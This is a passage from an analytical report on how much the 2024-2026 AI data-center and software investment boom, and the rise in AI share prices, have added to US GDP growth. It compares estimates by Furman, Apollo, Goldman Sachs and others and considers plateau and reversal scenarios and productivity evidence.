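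It is unclear how much of the rise in interest rates is due to AI. Fortune (2026) also lists federal deficits, inflation and higher oil prices from the Iran war as causes. Jonathan Hill, a strategist at Barclays, told BNN Bloomberg that real rates had risen while inflation expectations stayed contained, which fits an investment boom. But large government deficits could produce the same pattern. Total private investment has also not risen as a share of GDP, so AI may have changed what lenders finance more than how much they finance.

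### Share prices and consumer spending

The share-price gains behind the wealth effect have been large. Furman finds that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Their combined value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half.

Pantheon Macroeconomics estimated that households' holdings in the largest technology companies rose in value by $3.8 trillion in 2025. That raised consumer spending by 0.4% and added 0.3 percentage points to GDP growth, Edwards reports. Consumer spending was about $21.7 trillion a year, so the estimate implies that households spent about 2.3 cents of each dollar they gained.

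Other economists use different rates. The table applies each to the same $3.8 trillion gain.

| Estimate | Extra spending per dollar of stock wealth | Extra spending per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bivens | 2 cents | $76 billion | 0.2% |
| Pantheon | 2.3 cents (implied) | $87 billion | 0.3% |
| Alisdair McKay, Minneapolis Fed | 3 cents | $114 billion | 0.4% |
| Oxford Economics | 5 cents | $190 billion | 0.6% |

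The highest rate, 5 cents per dollar of added wealth, may be a mistake. Fortune's *It's getting harder to separate the stock market from the economy* equates it with Oxford Economics' finding that a 1% rise in stock wealth raises consumer spending by 0.05%. But households own about $40 trillion of shares, by Bivens's count, so a 1% rise is worth $400 billion. An extra 0.05% of consumer spending is about $11 billion, or 2.7 cents per dollar. If the percentage is right, Oxford Economics' estimate is close to the others.

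*Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026) finds that consumption responds more strongly to stock wealth than it used to. That is a reason to prefer the upper part of the range, though not necessarily 5 cents.

McKay told Horwich that the wealth effect was worth roughly 0.5% to 1% of GDP a year. At 3 cents of spending per dollar of wealth, this implies extra wealth of about $5.5 trillion to $11 trillion. The spending depends heavily on the wealthiest 10% of households, because they own almost 90% of Americans' stocks and mutual funds.

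*Revisiting the Wealth Effect* (2025) questions whether rising share prices cause people to spend more at all. Share prices and spending may instead rise together because profits and pay are growing. This objection applies to Pantheon's estimate, which is based on historical trends.

### Furman's FRB/US simulation

FRB/US is the economic model that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasts and policy analysis since 1996. It has 284 equations covering households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets, about 60 of which are estimated from decades of data. The Federal Reserve publishes the code, which Furman used to compare the economy with and without the AI boom.

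Furman first measured how much extra spending the boom had caused. He added up spending on computers, communications equipment and data center construction, then subtracted what businesses would have spent if the 2015–2022 trend had continued. The excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Total spending on these items was about 2.5% of GDP, so Furman attributes roughly half of it to the boom.

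Furman then assumed that 75% of the excess was spent on imports. The import share is about 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and 10% for construction. The model calculated how the remaining domestic spending would affect jobs, incomes, prices and interest rates. In another simulation, he added the rise in share prices.

| Effect by the third quarter of 2026 | Data center spending alone | With share prices |
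|---|---|---|
| Level of GDP | +0.3% | +0.6% |
| Unemployment rate | −0.1 percentage points | −0.3 percentage points |

US GDP is about $33.6 trillion a year, so the buildout involves about $440 billion of extra spending but raises GDP by only about $100 billion. Imports explain nearly all of the difference:

domestic spending = 1.3% × (1 − 0.75) = 0.33% of GDP

This is almost the same as the simulated effect of 0.3%. Workers who build data centers spend their pay, which raises GDP further, but higher interest rates and other offsets must lower GDP by about as much.

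Menzie Chinn responded on the day Furman published, in *Furman and FRB/US on the AI Boom's Impact* (2026). He called the piece "a must read" for anyone who wants a more general equilibrium view, in which spending, prices and interest rates all respond to one another. He reproduced graphs of the results but did not test the assumptions.

### The Federal Reserve's assumed response

Furman assumes that the Federal Reserve raises interest rates when inflation rises or the economy produces more than it can sustain. The economy was already near full employment and inflation was above the 2% target, so in the model, extra demand from AI leads to higher rates, which reduce investment in areas such as housing.

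The rule is "inertial", which means that the Federal Reserve moves gradually toward its desired rate. A simple version would be:

new rate = 0.85 × last quarter's rate + 0.15 × desired rate

If the boom raised GDP 0.6% above its sustainable level and this raised the desired rate by 0.6 percentage points, the actual rate would rise by 0.09 points in the first quarter and by a total of about 0.44 points after two years. The boom would therefore raise GDP more at first than later, when borrowers face most of the rate increase.

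In practice, the Federal Reserve left its benchmark rate at 3.75% to 4% on 28 October 2026. Rainey (2026) reports in *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation* that two of the 12 voters wanted a quarter-point increase. The chair, Kevin Warsh, said most of his colleagues did not think the economy was too strong, and argued that productivity growth allowed the economy to grow faster without inflation. Traders were betting on a December increase, according to Gioino (2026) in *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*.

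If the Federal Reserve is reacting less than Furman's rule assumes, the boom has probably raised both GDP and inflation by more than in the simulation. But leaving rates unchanged can be a response to AI, because officials might have cut them without the boom. Minutes quoted in the Kenan Institute's *Balancing Growth and Inflation in an AI-Fueled Economy* (2026) list strong AI-related demand among the reasons most participants gave that inflation might stay high.

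### Comparing the simulation with Apollo's 65%

Furman's 0.6% and Apollo's 65% measure different things. Furman estimates how much higher GDP is because of the AI boom that began in mid-2024, while Apollo estimates AI investment's share of GDP growth over three quarters of 2026. Furman also leaves out software, counts only spending above trend and subtracts imports.

Furman's figure implies that data center spending caused about 5% of GDP growth between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2026, or about 11% with share prices included. GDP grew by about 5.5% over that period, based on the figures available when both estimates appeared and assuming that growth in the second half of 2024 matched the 2.4% average that the Economic Policy Institute gives for the previous five years.

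The share could be higher in Apollo's window because AI spending was still rising quickly in 2026. But even if the whole 0.6% effect had built up in those three quarters, it would account for only 30% of the 2.02% growth. Data center spending alone would account for 15%.

Adjusting Apollo's estimate toward Furman's method is another way to compare the two. The table uses the rough split between software and hardware from the previous section and Furman's 75% import share.

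| Step | Contribution over three quarters | Share of 2.02% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's estimate | 1.30 points | 64% |
| Leave out software | 0.70 points | 35% |
| Subtract imported hardware | 0.18 points | 9% |

Counting only hardware above trend would reduce the last figure further. A contribution of up to 0.18 points in nine months is easy to reconcile with Furman's 0.3% since mid-2024, so both estimates could be consistent with the same amount of company spending on data centers.

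Software makes the largest difference. If it contributed 0.6 points in Apollo's window, about 0.44 points of that was above its 2022–2024 trend. Adding this excess to the simulation could more than double the 0.3% effect of the buildout, because most software is produced domestically. The true effect would be smaller, since some of the programmers would otherwise have written other software, and not all of the extra software is for AI.

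Panday and Gruenwald's above-trend estimate, which includes software, was larger for the second quarter of 2025 than Furman's figure for the buildout more than a year later.

### How much the import share matters

Furman warns that his simulation is "just one model, not the definitive truth". He also writes that, based on trade data, the import share could be higher than 75%. The next table shows roughly how the results would change, assuming the effect of the buildout stays proportional to domestic spending and that share prices add 0.3%.

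| Share imported | Domestic spending, as a share of GDP | Effect of buildout on GDP | With share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.52% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 75% | 0.33% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 85% | 0.20% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 0.13% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The cost of a new data center is a reason to consider the lower share. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a large AI campus costs about $41 billion per gigawatt of power capacity, two-thirds of it for computing equipment and one-third for buildings and power. Applying Furman's import shares to that mix gives about 60%. But Furman leaves out power plants, and companies also install new servers in existing buildings, so equipment makes up a larger share of his total than of a new campus's cost.

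Even with an import share of 60%, the combined effect is less than 1% of GDP after more than two years, so a different import share would not bring Furman's result close to Apollo's.

### Productivity and expectations

The simulation leaves out any increase in productivity from AI, including what the new data centers help businesses produce. Furman thinks a small increase has begun but calls the signs of it debatable.

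Other evidence supports leaving out AI's effect on productivity for now. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that this effect has been small so far. They attribute the recent improvement in productivity growth mostly to factors that predate generative AI. Horwich cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts productivity for how intensively businesses use their workers and equipment. That measure has trended down since 2024.

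If AI starts to raise productivity, the simulation will understate its effect. The economy could then produce more without higher inflation, and the Federal Reserve would have less reason to raise rates.

People in Furman's simulation also base their expectations on past data, so they don't spend more today in anticipation of AI making them richer. The Kenan Institute suggests that some households and businesses do spend more for this reason, which would raise demand further. Horwich's interviews with McKay and another Minneapolis Fed economist, Cristina Arellano, support Furman's assumption. Neither thinks many households connect a richer future economy with their own incomes.

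### How much of the stock market's rise is due to AI

Share prices account for half of Furman's 0.6%, so the result depends on how much of their rise AI caused. The seven companies in his comparison produced 40% of the market's gain. Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, estimates that AI-related stocks have produced 50–60% of the gain since 2022. Using 60% instead of 40% would make the wealth effect 50% larger.

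But some of the large technology companies' share gains would probably have happened without AI, since they already made huge profits from advertising and office software before ChatGPT. One rough adjustment is to assume that, without AI, the seven companies would have matched the rest of the market. A company whose value tripled gained 200%, compared with about 50% for the rest of the market, so AI would explain the other 150 percentage points, or three-quarters of the gain.

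This adjustment could also attribute too little to AI. The rest of the market includes companies that supply data centers with power and equipment, and investors may expect AI to raise profits in many other industries. But the seven companies might have beaten the market without AI, as technology companies often have.

### Other estimates of the combined effect

Pantheon's two estimates, for AI capital spending and for the wealth effect, add up to about 0.7 percentage points of growth in 2025. Furman's 0.6% built up over more than two years, an average of less than 0.3 points a year. The gap may be partly because 2025 was an unusually strong year for AI spending and share prices. Pantheon also appears to have added the two boosts without allowing for higher interest rates or for projects that AI displaced.

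Bivens, like Furman, considers the wealth effect more important than the capital spending. He found that AI-related investment added about 0.4 points to growth in an average year from 2007 to 2019 and 0.76 points in the first half of 2025, an excess of about 0.35 points. By adding the wealth effect and rounding up "aggressively", he could get close to 1% of GDP over a year. That total doesn't subtract imports, which he guessed might supply a third or more of the equipment. If the import share were Furman's figure of 75%, the excess investment would add only about 0.1 points, and most of Bivens's total would come from the stock market.

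## What would happen to growth if AI spending levelled off

AI investment adds to GDP growth only while businesses keep increasing it. If they spend the same amount two years in a row, AI investment contributes nothing to growth in the second year, although it is still a large part of GDP.

### A four-year example

Suppose an economy produces $30 trillion a year, including $400 billion of AI investment. Domestic factories supply all the equipment, prices don't change, and the rest of the economy grows by $450 billion a year.

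| Year | AI investment | Change | Contribution to growth | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $700 billion | +$300 billion | 1.0 points | 2.5% |
| 2 | $1,000 billion | +$300 billion | 1.0 points | 2.4% |
| 3 | $1,000 billion | 0 | 0 | 1.4% |
| 4 | $700 billion | −$300 billion | −0.9 points | 0.5% |

Growth drops by one percentage point in the third year, when AI investment levels off, though GDP is still $600 billion higher than it would have been without the boom. In the fourth year, businesses invest as much in AI as they did in the first, but growth is 0.5%, compared with 2.5% in the first year.

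GDP growth can slow even when AI spending is at a record high. If businesses had raised AI investment to $1,150 billion in the third year, its contribution to GDP growth would have fallen from 1.0 percentage points to about 0.5.

Imports make all these effects smaller. If three-quarters of the equipment came from abroad, the plateau would lower growth by about a quarter of a percentage point, because foreign suppliers would lose most of the sales growth.

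In Apollo's figures, the economy grew at an annualized rate of 2.7% over the first three quarters of 2026. If businesses had held AI investment at its late-2025 level, growth would have been about 1.7%, after subtracting AI investment's rough net contribution of 1.0 points. Subtracting its gross contribution of about 1.7 points would leave growth of 1.0%, but that ignores the fact that businesses would also have imported less equipment.

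### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, reports that Goldman's Jan Hatzius expects AI's boost to growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027. Hatzius thinks AI investment will keep rising, but that each year's increase will be a smaller share of GDP. He also expects less support for growth from a 2025 tax change that lets companies write off equipment immediately, and from the wealth effect, which Goldman puts at 0.25% of GDP over the past year.

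An earlier Goldman Sachs forecast, *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026), shows the same slowdown. It puts AI investment in the United States at 1.8% of GDP in 2026, 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. The share rises by 0.7 percentage points in 2027 but only 0.3 in 2028, so AI's contribution to growth would fall by about half even as spending kept rising.

Goldman also expects AI investment's share of global GDP to show its biggest year-over-year rise in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). This fits Hatzius's earlier peak, because a year-over-year change in early 2027 still includes the increases of late 2026.

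None of this is a forecast of recession. Goldman expects the US economy to grow 2.4% in 2027, according to *高盛2027年经济展望* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. Reuters reports that Goldman expects AI spending to be running at nearly 4% of GDP by the end of that year.

Other forecasts cover the capital spending of the largest cloud companies.

| Forecast | Companies | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
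| Moody's | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave | $800 billion | Over $1 trillion |
| Company guidance for 2026, analysts' consensus for 2027 | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta | $720–740 billion | $1.04 trillion |
| TrendForce | Nine US and Chinese companies | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion |

The Moody's forecast comes from 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026). EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the companies' own guidance, and 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026) gives the consensus reported by the investment bank Jefferies. The third forecast, by the technology research firm TrendForce, appears in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

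TrendForce expects spending growth to slow from 106% in 2026 to 60% in 2027. But the annual increase in dollars would rise from about $490 billion to about $570 billion, because the 60% applies to a much larger base. The dollar increase matters more for GDP than the percentage does, so on this forecast the boost to growth would not fade in 2027.

Applying such forecasts to US growth requires subtracting what the companies spend on data centers abroad and on things other than AI. Goldman Sachs estimates that the usual total for hyperscalers overstates AI investment in the United States by about $200 billion in 2026, even though that total leaves out private AI companies. Imports must also be subtracted.

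The third adjustment is for prices. Moody's expects chip shortages and limited power supplies to make data centers slower and more expensive to build. Its forecast implies that AI spending will rise at least 25% in dollar terms. If equipment prices rose 13%, close to the annualized rate for computers in the third quarter of 2026, 25% more spending would buy only about 11% more equipment. Real AI investment could therefore level off while companies kept reporting record budgets.

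Forecasts for 2027 also depend on projects that companies had not yet planned when the forecasts were published. Brandsaas and Garcia, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, estimated that data center investment in 2027 could range from $360 billion to $930 billion. They assumed for the low figure that new plans would arrive at a quarter of their average pace in 2024 and 2025, and for the high figure that they would arrive at twice that average.

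In August, Goldman Sachs found that its leading indicators, which include imports of chipmaking equipment in Taiwan and South Korea and rental prices for AI chips, showed no sign of an imminent slowdown. But in November, Christopher Wood of Jefferies thought the spending race might peak in 2026, or at least pause, and Jefferies suggested that credit markets could cause the turn, 金融界 reports.

### Why a plateau might not last

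Servers wear out or become obsolete, so companies have to keep buying them just to maintain their computing capacity. This sets a minimum for spending, but one well below the current level.

Goldman Sachs estimates that the world will have invested $1.8 trillion in AI from 2022 to the end of 2026. If all of that needed replacing every five years, replacement would cost $360 billion a year. Goldman put total AI investment in 2026 at about $1 trillion, so companies could cut spending by almost two-thirds and still maintain their existing capacity. Buildings last longer than five years, which would make the cut larger.

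AI spending can therefore stay level only if companies keep adding capacity. If demand for computing stopped growing, spending would fall, as in the fourth year of the example.

### Comparisons with housing, telecoms and railroads

*The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) compares the boom with two earlier ones, using figures given as shares of US GDP.

| Boom | Start | Peak | Fastest rise |
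|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms, late 1990s | 0.8% | 1.2% (2000) | About 0.15 points a year |
| Housing, mid-1990s to 2005 | 4.4% | 6.6% (2005) | 0.5 points a year |
| Data centers, 2023 to 2027 | 0.6% | 3.1% (2027 forecast) | 0.85 points a year |

The starting shares for telecoms and housing are the peak shares minus the total rises Slok gives, 0.4 and 2.2 percentage points respectively. Data center spending is less than half the size that housing was at its peak, but it has grown faster, and how fast spending changes determines its contribution to growth.

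Housing investment fell from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0% at the end of 2008. Slok blames this fall for the severity of the 2007–09 recession. He argues that AI spending, which has risen by 0.85 percentage points a year, could fall about as fast.

The comparison with the housing bust exaggerates the danger to US output, because imports account for much more of AI spending than of housing construction. Using Furman's import shares of 10% for construction and 75% for the whole data center buildout, the housing bust cut domestic spending by about 2.9% of GDP (3.2 × 0.9). If hyperscalers' spending fell from 3.1% of GDP back to its 2025 level of 1.4%, the domestic loss would be about 0.4% of GDP (1.7 × 0.25), a seventh of the loss from the housing bust. The housing bust also bankrupted lenders and left many families owing more than their homes were worth.

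The telecoms bust is a closer match, since it followed a boom in technology investment and share prices. Slok writes that the collapse in telecoms investment tipped the economy into its mildest postwar recession. But the boom had raised telecoms investment by only 0.4% of GDP, so reversing that increase would not have been enough to cause a recession. Falling share prices and cuts to other business investment must have caused much of the downturn. An AI bust could likewise hurt the economy by more than the direct effect of lower spending on construction and equipment.

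The forecasts Slok used already include a plateau, with analysts expecting hyperscalers to spend about 3% of GDP each year from 2027 to 2029. If the economy grows 2% a year and this spending stays at 3% of GDP, it would make a gross contribution to growth of 0.06 percentage points a year, compared with about 0.85 points when its share of GDP was rising.

Railroad building lasted much longer, about 25 years by Apollo's count, and averaged a somewhat larger share of GDP than Apollo expects for AI. The asset manager Vanguard charts the rise in investment from the start of each boom. Railroads peaked at about 1.3 percentage points near the fifth year and telecoms at about 1.2 slightly later, while AI reached about 1.1 between the third and fourth years. Goldman Sachs finds that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2–5% of GDP, so AI spending could rise further, but that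 range is too wide to predict when the rise will stop.

### Furman's simulations of a plateau and a reversal

Furman also used the FRB/US model to project how different paths for data center spending would affect the economy. These projections leave out software and share prices. The table shows effects compared with an economy without the boom.

| Data center spending above trend | Effect on GDP | Effect on unemployment rate |
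|---|---|---|
| Actual, third quarter of 2026 (1.3% of GDP) | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Levels off at 1.6% of GDP, end of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Rises by another 0.5% of GDP a year, end of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

In the plateau scenario, GDP gains only 0.15% in a little over two years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. It gained about 0.13 points a year between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2026. Levelling off would therefore reduce annual growth by less than 0.1 points. The effect on GDP keeps building for a while because spending rises until the end of 2026 and higher incomes take time to raise consumption.

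A plateau in software spending could slow growth more. By the rough split used earlier, software contributed 0.6 of Apollo's 1.3 cumulative points, or about 0.8 points annualized, and most of it is produced domestically. But businesses might keep increasing their software spending after data center construction levelled off.

Furman then considers a reversal, in which the data center boom ends and AI shares lose their gains. He estimates that this would cut growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, but would cause "nothing resembling a recession". Subtracting the first-year loss from Goldman's 2.4% forecast for 2027 would leave growth of about 1.9%.

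FRB/US gives this mild result because it is "basically symmetric", in Furman's words, so the end of a boom that added little to GDP also subtracts little, though it does so faster. Imports fall along with investment, which limits the drop in GDP. The Federal Reserve also lowers interest rates as the economy weakens, which helps housing and other investment. Furman considers the model consistent and plausible, and more reliable than many other answers.

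He is also cautious about the result. He thinks the main risk is the stock market, which accounted for about half of the boom's effect on GDP. And people in the model base their expectations on past data, so they don't immediately cancel plans when they hear the boom is over. In an earlier interview, Furman said a shallow recession was possible but that lower interest rates would offset it, according to a summary by Buyside Digest.

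### Debt and interest rates

A bust is less likely to mirror the boom if companies have borrowed heavily to build. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York blog, reports that the largest AI companies' capital spending began to exceed their operating cash flow in late 2025, and that the companies borrowed more than $100 billion.

According to Moody's, the six companies in its forecast generated $644 billion of cash after dividends in the year to June 2026, less than their planned capital spending of $800 billion for 2026. The five largest owed about $770 billion in mid-2026, by Moody's adjusted measure. They had also committed to $2.8 trillion of further spending, including $1 trillion for data center leases that had not yet begun, 金融界 reports.

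These commitments make an abrupt stop in 2027 less likely, because companies can't easily cancel their leases, but they would make a later bust worse, because the payments continue even if demand for AI disappoints. Moody's thinks most of the technology giants can afford more debt and that more of the risk will move to the banks, private credit funds and other investors financing data centers. If those lenders took losses, they might lend less to companies unrelated to AI, an effect that Furman's symmetric simulation doesn't obviously capture.

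Bivens agreed that AI spending could reverse quickly but did not expect a reversal to cause a financial crisis, "at least not yet". He recommended the standard response to a recession, in which the government supports demand and the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates. Inflation above the Federal Reserve's target could delay those cuts.

If AI companies borrowed less, interest rates could fall and other businesses could revive some of the projects they had postponed. Lichtenberg reports that long-term rates in developed economies have risen by about one percentage point since early 2026, and that Hatzius estimates this will subtract a cumulative 0.6% from GDP if it lasts. Hatzius attributes part of the rise to AI-linked borrowing and part to government deficits.

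### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

AI shares were already falling before Furman published his reversal scenario on 9 November 2026. Lichtenberg reports that in late October, as the shares fell, Hatzius told clients that worries about how long the boom could last had grown in recent weeks.

The full reversal in the simulation would require a very large fall in share prices. Shares that have tripled, for example, would have to lose two-thirds of their value to erase the gain. Hatzius expected the wealth effect to fade gradually if shares performed as Goldman's strategists forecast, and faster if AI shares continued to fall.

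Credit markets also weakened. Jefferies reported that investors were demanding noticeably higher returns on corporate bonds and paying more for insurance against default, and that they seemed less willing to finance AI projects. Yet forecasts for capital spending held up, and on 1 December Moody's still expected more than $1 trillion in 2027.

Economists can't yet answer the question from GDP figures, because households usually take several quarters to adjust their spending, and builders finish projects already under way. If growth slows in 2027, economists will still have to separate the effect of share prices from the effects of energy costs and interest rates, which also rose in 2026.

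### What labor productivity can detect

If AI made businesses more productive, the economy could continue to grow without further increases in AI spending. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist of the payments company Stripe, found that labor productivity (output per hour worked) rose 2.5% over a year, compared with an average of 1.6% over the previous two decades, according to Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026).

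Tedeschi concluded that AI was not driving the improvement in productivity so far, and the timing supports this. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts labor productivity growth at 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and 2.4% since 2022. The pickup began around the time OpenAI launched ChatGPT, before many companies were using generative AI. Carollo and colleagues reached the same conclusion, but they still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity.

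Labor productivity also rises when businesses simply give workers more equipment. Economists separate this effect from improvements in efficiency with a formula that, leaving out changes in workers' skills, is:

labor productivity growth ≈ total factor productivity growth + capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour

Suppose labor productivity grows 2.4%, capital receives 35% of income, and capital per hour grows 4%. The additional capital explains 1.4 percentage points of that growth (35% × 4%), which leaves 1.0 point for total factor productivity.

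If AI investment stopped rising, the stock of computers and buildings would grow more slowly and add less to labor productivity. Only growth in total factor productivity could continue without ever more equipment.

### Total factor productivity and profits

In October 2026, Slok found no sign of AI in total factor productivity, as described in Apollo's *No Signs of AI in the Productivity Data*. Lichtenberg reports that Slok used the San Francisco Fed's utilization-adjusted measure. Without that adjustment, a factory that adds overtime shifts in a busy year could appear to have become more efficient.

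Total factor productivity is the growth left over after economists account for labor and capital. It doesn't show whether AI caused a change, and it includes any errors in measuring output or capital. If the statistics miss improvements in software, for example, they will probably miss part of AI's effect on productivity too.

The buildout may even lower the measure at first. Suppose data centers increase the nation's capital by 2%, but customers use so little of the new capacity that output rises only 0.5%. With hours unchanged, total factor productivity growth is:

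0.5% − 35% × 2% = −0.2%

Growth would recover when customers used more of the AI capacity. Economists call a dip followed by a rise a J-curve. In Apollo's *Waiting for the AI J-Curve*, Slok allowed that AI might follow one but did not assume it would.

Slok also found that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were rising at the "Magnificent Seven", the largest technology companies, but flat across the rest of the S&P 500. According to Lichtenberg, Slok wrote that mainstream companies had begun to treat AI use as a cost to control, while start-ups continued to spend more. If most large companies cut back, demand for new data centers would depend on a narrower group of customers.

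Company profits include the gains from AI that companies keep, but can leave out gains that go to customers. If every insurer uses AI to process claims at a lower cost, competition may force them all to cut premiums. Margins could then stay the same even though the industry has become more efficient. Slok's evidence is therefore stronger on whether AI has rewarded shareholders than on whether it has raised productivity.

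### Studies of companies and industries

Studies of individual companies can tie changes more directly to AI. In March 2026, Goldman found no meaningful economy-wide relationship between AI and productivity, but it did find gains of about 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*).

Both findings can be true, because a 30% gain on tasks that make up 2% of the economy's work would raise total productivity by only about 0.6%. Spread over three years, that is 0.2 percentage points a year, which ordinary revisions to GDP could hide.

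*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed US executives, found a similar gap. Many companies used AI, but few used it deeply. Executives believed AI had made their companies more productive and expected larger gains, but measured gains were smaller than they perceived. The gains seemed to come more from new products and higher demand than from lower costs, so a study that measures only savings would miss many of them.

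In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) found in their main model that AI raised productivity and reduced the inputs industries needed. The result was less robust when they changed their assumption about when AI became widespread. It is consistent with Furman's view that a small gain has begun, but too fragile to prove it.

Forecasts of the eventual gain are also modest. Fortune (2026) reports that the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, for a total of 1.5% by 2035. In *AI Is Hiding from the Productivity Data*, Baker reviews academic estimates that Slok compiled and finds that they vary widely, but that none predicts a productivity surge large enough to justify the share prices of the time.

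### How long earlier technologies took

The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to Fortune (2026), labor productivity began to accelerate faster than total factor productivity nine years later, around mid-1996, and the full benefits of the internet took several more years to appear. A similar gap between the two measures has opened during the AI boom.

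Baily, Byrne and colleagues argue that generative AI has the features of a general-purpose technology, one that many industries adopt and that leads to further inventions. They expect it to raise productivity but note that businesses have historically taken a long time to integrate such technologies. Companies have to redesign jobs and retrain staff, which takes longer than buying the technology. Goldman Sachs' 2023 forecast, *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, allowed several years for adoption, so even this optimistic forecast is consistent with no visible effect yet.

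The telecoms bust shows that productivity gains can outlast an investment boom. According to CSIS's *The Greenspan Lesson for the AI Race*, labor productivity grew more than 2% a year through 2003 despite the crash in internet shares, and averaged 3.15% from 1996 to 2003. Companies kept finding uses for equipment and networks they had already bought.

But those gains did not prevent the recession of 2001. Higher productivity lets an economy produce more, while a bust reduces what people and businesses want to buy. If companies use AI to produce the same output with fewer workers, demand may fall further before higher profits or lower prices lead to new spending. Hatzius expects AI investment to pay off eventually but warns that one important way it does so, by disrupting the labor market, hurts the economy in the short run.

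Timing aside, Penn Wharton's 0.1 to 0.2 points of added growth a year would replace the loss in Furman's plateau scenario, which is less than 0.1 points a year. It would replace less than half of the loss in the first year of his reversal scenario, which is half a point, and at most a fifth of AI investment's contribution in 2026, which was 1.0 annualized points by the rough net estimate.
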